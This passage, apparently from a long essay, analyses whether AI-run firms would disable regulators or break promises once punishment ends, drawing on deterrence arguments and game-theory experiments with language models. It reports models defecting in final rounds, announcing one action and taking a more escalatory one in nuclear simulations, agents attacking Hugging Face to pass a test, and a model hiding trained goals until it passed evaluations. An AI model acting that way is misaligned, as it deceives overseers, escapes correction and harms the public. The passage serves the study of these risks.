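A more serious difficulty is that if data centres are vulnerable to sabotage, anyone might sabotage them, including an organization that wants to cripple its rivals before they can stop it. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike. If a hidden attack has spoiled a follower's training run, the follower may not know who did it, or even that anyone did, and has lost some of the AI it would have used to strike back. States with nuclear weapons can still threaten revenge by other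 means, but weaker states and all private organizations cannot.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines when the threat would work. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack, and breaks the argument into three steps.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
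| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent. These are one person's judgements. Raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent.

The threat of attack is credible only when the lead is large enough to frighten the follower. A state that expects to catch up quickly, or to steal the leader's model, has no reason to risk an attack. Holding back is safe if a small lead is harmless. But if faster AI makes a lead of a few weeks decisive, the leader may strike while the follower still expects to catch up.

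Rivals also have no obvious moment to act, because AI research speeds up gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney notes that a leader could enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke anyone. He replies that an unclear limit can still deter, as Russia is more careful about flying into NATO airspace than it would be if nobody ever shot aircraft down. He adds that a state can make its limits known by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

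The leader might also think its rival is bluffing, or fight back because giving way would look weak. If it did agree to slow down, each side would still worry that the other was continuing in secret. Delaney thinks a lasting settlement depends crucially on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

### From states to firms

Hendrycks and colleagues write about states, whereas a private firm that sabotaged a competitor's data centre would itself be committing a breach. Delaney points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, so a foreign threat would work only if it led the government to restrain the company. That could take longer than the company needs to benefit from its breach.

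The firm's own government is in a much stronger position. It can order an electricity company to disconnect a data centre or block deliveries of chips, and a payments firm would not respond with military force. Only one authority has to be willing to act, as in the sabotage proposal, and a clear law could specify in advance what would trigger the order. An AI-run armed force, however, might be able to resist the people sent to disconnect it.

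Firms are probably worse than states at forming coalitions. Competition law in many countries restricts agreements among competitors to refuse to deal with another competitor, so the other payment processors might need official permission before they could cut off a firm that had disabled its regulator. Firms are also easier to buy, because the owners of a small processor can sell it at a good price, while a ruler who surrenders to a conqueror may lose everything. If the leader in the example bought two of its five rivals before breaking any law, it would already be ahead by 5 to 3. An authority reviewing those mergers would ordinarily consider their effect on prices, but it should also consider which firms would be left to resist the leader.

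Firms have a better motive than states to report a cheat, because they can win the customers of a firm that loses its licence. If five rivals split the payments firm's business equally, each would gain €2 million a year, while gathering evidence might be a one-time cost of a few hundred thousand euros for one of them. A rival would then pay for the investigation even if the other four contributed nothing. It would have no reason to pay if it expected the regulator to be out of action before the complaint arrived.

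## Would AI-run organizations take the gain if they could?

If the regulator is out of action and no rival will pay for an investigation, only the payments firm's own AI systems can still hold it back. Every threshold so far assumes that these systems compare the value of a breach with the value of good conduct and do whatever is worth more. Real systems might instead keep their word when breaking it would pay, or fail to notice that it would. (A firm can also break rules without anyone weighing the gain, as the teams of agents that divided a consultancy's work did.)

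### Promises to people who cannot punish

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI no one could punish would break its promises. Their argument depends on the AI not valuing promises for their own sake. A developer could try to train it to value them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training to produce some preference related to promises, not the intended one. They compare this to the human taste for ice cream, which grew out of evolution's pressure to reproduce but does nothing for reproduction.

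They exempt weaker AIs, because training to talk like honourable people still controls much of what those AIs do. But they think a far more capable successor is effectively a different person, and that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. The payments firm's contracts would still bind the company after it upgraded its AI, but the new model might not be as inclined to honour them as the old one was.

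Suppose a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both a developer and the developer's own AI. The AI offers to look after people if the developer lets it grow first. Both sides would gain, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the deal fails even if the AI can bind itself to its promise, because people could not tell whether it had, and the AI might be wrong about what it will want later.

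An AI-run payments firm might promise good conduct in return for lighter supervision. The regulator would then be in a similar position to someone considering a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the car works, and the salesman's promises don't help, because a dishonest salesman would make the same ones. Some salesmen are honest only with mechanics, who can spot a bad car. Similarly, a firm's good record with expert auditors is weak evidence of how it treats small shops.

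A larger gain from entrenchment hardly affects this argument, which already assumes that nobody can punish the AI. Its weak point is the prediction about what training will produce, because nobody has an AI that capable to test. Even the historical example is mixed, since Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some European factions mostly kept their deals with Native American tribes.

### Restraint as a price or a rule

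Some researchers think training may already have given AI systems a restraint that doesn't depend on punishment. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, suggests that certain models cooperate as a "terminal value", meaning they treat cooperation as good in itself.

Whether such restraint survives a bigger prize depends on how it works. It could act like a price, as the dislike of lying does for Carlsmith's employee. If the AI's dislike of a breach is worth c, it attempts one only when

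p > (Vh − Vf + c)/(Ve − Vf).

With the starting values of 100 for good conduct, 1,000 for entrenchment and nothing after failure, a dislike of breaching worth 500 raises the break-even probability of success from 10 per cent to 60 per cent. If entrenchment becomes ten times as valuable and the dislike stays at 500, the break-even probability falls to 6 per cent. A fixed dislike, however strong, therefore eventually stops deterring a breach if the prize keeps growing.

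Restraint could also act like a rule. A system that will not disable a regulator for any gain has no break-even probability, so a larger gain makes no difference. But the rule restrains only the actions it covers, so the same system might still agree to delay the regulator's data requests, or to buy the company that runs its computers, and get much the same result.

### Limited and unlimited wants

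An AI may also turn down a breach because it already has nearly everything it wants. Suppose two AI systems each get 5 a year from good conduct and would get 50 a year after entrenchment, with d = 0.95 and nothing after failure. The first always wants more, so good conduct is worth 100 to it and entrenchment 1,000, and it gains from attempting a breach if the chance of success is more than 10 per cent. The second has no use for anything beyond 6 a year, so entrenchment is worth only 120 to it and the chance of success must be more than about 83 per cent.

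If entrenchment becomes ten times as valuable, the first system needs only a 1 per cent chance of success, but the second still needs 83 per cent. Wants that tail off without reaching a limit give less protection. An organization that values money by its square root would need a 10 per cent chance, down from 32 per cent.

A system with limited wants may still want to be sure of satisfying them. If the owners have a one in ten chance each year of replacing the second system, good conduct is worth only about 34 to it, and its threshold falls to 29 per cent. An aim can also look limited when it is not. A system that only wants never to lose a customer could always use more money and control to make that loss less likely. Letting satisfied systems keep what they have would therefore encourage good conduct more than offering them additional gains.

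### Can trade make peace worth more?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a case for peace that does not depend on the AI being honourable or easily satisfied. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who wrote the model of leaders and followers with Kirk-Giannini.

In one illustrative model, an AI of roughly human ability has goals that differ from its owner's. The law treats the AI as property, so the owner can switch it off or retrain it, and has good reason to do so once a better AI is available. The AI can foresee this. People and the AI each get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

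Threatening an AI with penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Giving it a right to stay switched on doesn't solve the problem, since people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI grew more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades that left both better off, and an attack would end those trades.

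Suppose trade is worth 150 a year to each side. With d = 0.95, that adds 3,000 to the value of peace, so peace is worth 6,000 to each side and a lone attack is worth 5,000. Each side now prefers peace if it expects peace from the other. If it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing.

For trade to keep deterring an attack, its value has to grow with the gain from attacking. If a successful lone attack became worth 50,000, trade would have to be worth more than 2,350 a year to each side. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving them the less valuable tasks and spending its own time on the rest. But they accept that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably may need nothing from people. They also accept that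 no court could enforce a contract not to attack, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

Their argument applies less well to the payments firm, because its breach would not end trade. In their model, an attack destroys or permanently disempowers the trading partner. The payments firm wants to disable its regulator and keep serving the shops at a higher price. Trade gives it a reason to keep the shops in business, but not to keep the regulator working. The shops could refuse to deal with the firm if another processor were still available.

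The firm can already own property and make contracts, as any company can. The proposal would matter more to the AI systems that run it, because it would give them something to lose. Systems whose best harmless alternative is worth almost nothing to them will attempt a breach even when it is very unlikely to succeed. If they could earn and keep property worth 100 to them, they would need the 10 per cent chance of success in the starting example before attempting one. A court could also fine them. But they might spend the property on preparing a breach, a risk that Salib and Goldstein discuss and think is smaller than it looks.

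### Games that might end at any moment

Economists' predictions about repeated games are easy to test on AI systems because researchers can tell a model how likely the game is to continue. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which AI models played against classic computer strategies and one another. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompts included the probability that the match would end after each round and set a high total score as the goal.

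Cheating a partner who never forgives gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. By the basic condition, cooperating is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Does cooperation pay? | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
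| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the calculation predicts and stopped cooperating when the game was unlikely to continue. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least rewarding. After each phase, the researchers gave successful players more copies. When the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and no GPT-4o mini players remained.

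Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. All five AI models they used, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, are now badly outdated. So the results show that two models can behave completely differently, but not how current models behave.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), along with the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points in four games where cheating benefits the individual but hurts the group. The models played each game once, then again under rules designed to make cooperation worthwhile.

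In the table, 0 is the result when everybody cheats and 100 is the result when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Rule | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no added rule | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated game with the same partner, 80% chance of another round | 59 | 99 |
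| New partner each round, with a record of its past conduct | 23–32 | Not tested |
| A trusted mediator that players can let choose for them | 70 | 100 |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80 | 100 |

Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues found that in single games the recent models usually cheated every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. So reasoning alone does not explain the drop in cooperation. The recent models' better reasoning did not prevent cooperation either, since they often cooperated when the rules rewarded it, mostly citing their own interests.

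These results support Salib and Goldstein's view that binding contracts are valuable. In the experiment, though, no player could disable the system that enforced the payments. The first row is closer to conditions after entrenchment, and in that row the last column is even worse than the one before it. Owners who keep replacing their AI with whichever one earns the most would select for good conduct while enforcement works and against it when enforcement fails.

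Reputation also depends on someone telling others how an agent behaved. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), reasoning models playing as self-interested agents always cheated when they could not exchange gossip, even in games with no fixed end.

### The last round

In a simple game, players are closest to being beyond punishment when they know they are in the last round. Affonso collected about 827,000 decisions from 25 models in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

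Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

The Claude result is the best evidence here that trained restraint can continue when cheating can no longer be punished, but the model may simply have treated the last round like any other. Opus 4.6 played against preset strategies, some of which cheated. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had cheated. If about 60 per cent of its partners cooperated in round nine, those habits alone would produce 57 per cent cooperation in round ten. Affonso accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish a model that values fairness from one that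 does not tend to reason backwards from the last round.

Smaller systems seem unable to do that reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, but did not cheat more as a known end approached. Still smaller models ignored whether the game had a fixed end. An organization run by such models might miss a profitable breach because it failed to recognize the opportunity, but upgrading the models would remove that protection.

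Restraint can also rise or fall between versions of a model. Overall cooperation fell from 50 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. But Affonso describes Gemini 3 Flash, like Gemini 3 Pro, as cooperating until the last round and then cheating.

Tests of this kind are easy to misread. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent through the fifteenth and last round. Its first version compared these rates with what theory predicts for players who know when the game will end. According to a later correction, the prompts never told the models when it would end, so they had no reason to think that defecting in the last round would go unpunished.

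### Simulated nuclear crises

Deadlines matter outside simple games too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, 12 of which had an explicit deadline. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. On a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, the highest level it typically reached rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one crisis, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, cited GPT-5.2's record in predicting that it would hold back. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, and a random accident built into the simulation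 turned this into all-out war.

An organization would behave this way if its chance to gain from a breach were about to end, and the opponent made the same mistake as an auditor who trusts a clean record. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The sample was also small, with only a handful of games per model.

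Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour gives some evidence on whether an AI's restraint gives way when enough is at stake or holds as a fixed rule. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the highest levels of escalation, 60 per cent of its actions went further than its announcements, so its honesty seems to have depended on the stakes. It also used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, but never launched an all-out nuclear war, even when it was losing. Payne thinks this limit came from training. If so, training gave it a rule that held under pressure but permitted nearly everything short of all-out nuclear war.

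Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, saw moves and countermoves escalate towards conflict in small trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, even when the models were aware of the risk. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

### From points to real power

Points in a game are a poor substitute for power because a model can't use them after the game ends. Power helps with almost any aim, so a system that doesn't care about points may still care about keeping control of its firm. Cheating in the last round of a game also gains very little and leaves the other player unharmed. Affonso mentions earlier work in which the stakes affected how much models cooperated, but no stake in a game comes close to permanent freedom from punishment.

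The instructions also matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games, where the prompt gave the rules and the history and asked for a choice. It consistently cheated in Tewolde and colleagues' games, which were played only once and in which it was told to maximize its own points. The games differed too, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But many owners would give an AI-run firm orders closer to "maximize your own points".

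Conduct in games should still be taken seriously, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test.

Several models in these experiments cheated once punishment stopped, so no one can assume that AI systems will behave well after it stops. But the experiments can't show how likely the payments firm's systems would be to disable a regulator. The 2026 experiments used models older than Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents at Hugging Face, and versions differ too much to project the results forward.

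A regulator could require the firm to test each new model, under the firm's own instructions, in a realistic setting where punishment visibly ends. But a model that recognized the test might behave well only until it had passed. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude to have unwanted goals, and the model decided to hide them until it had got through its evaluations.
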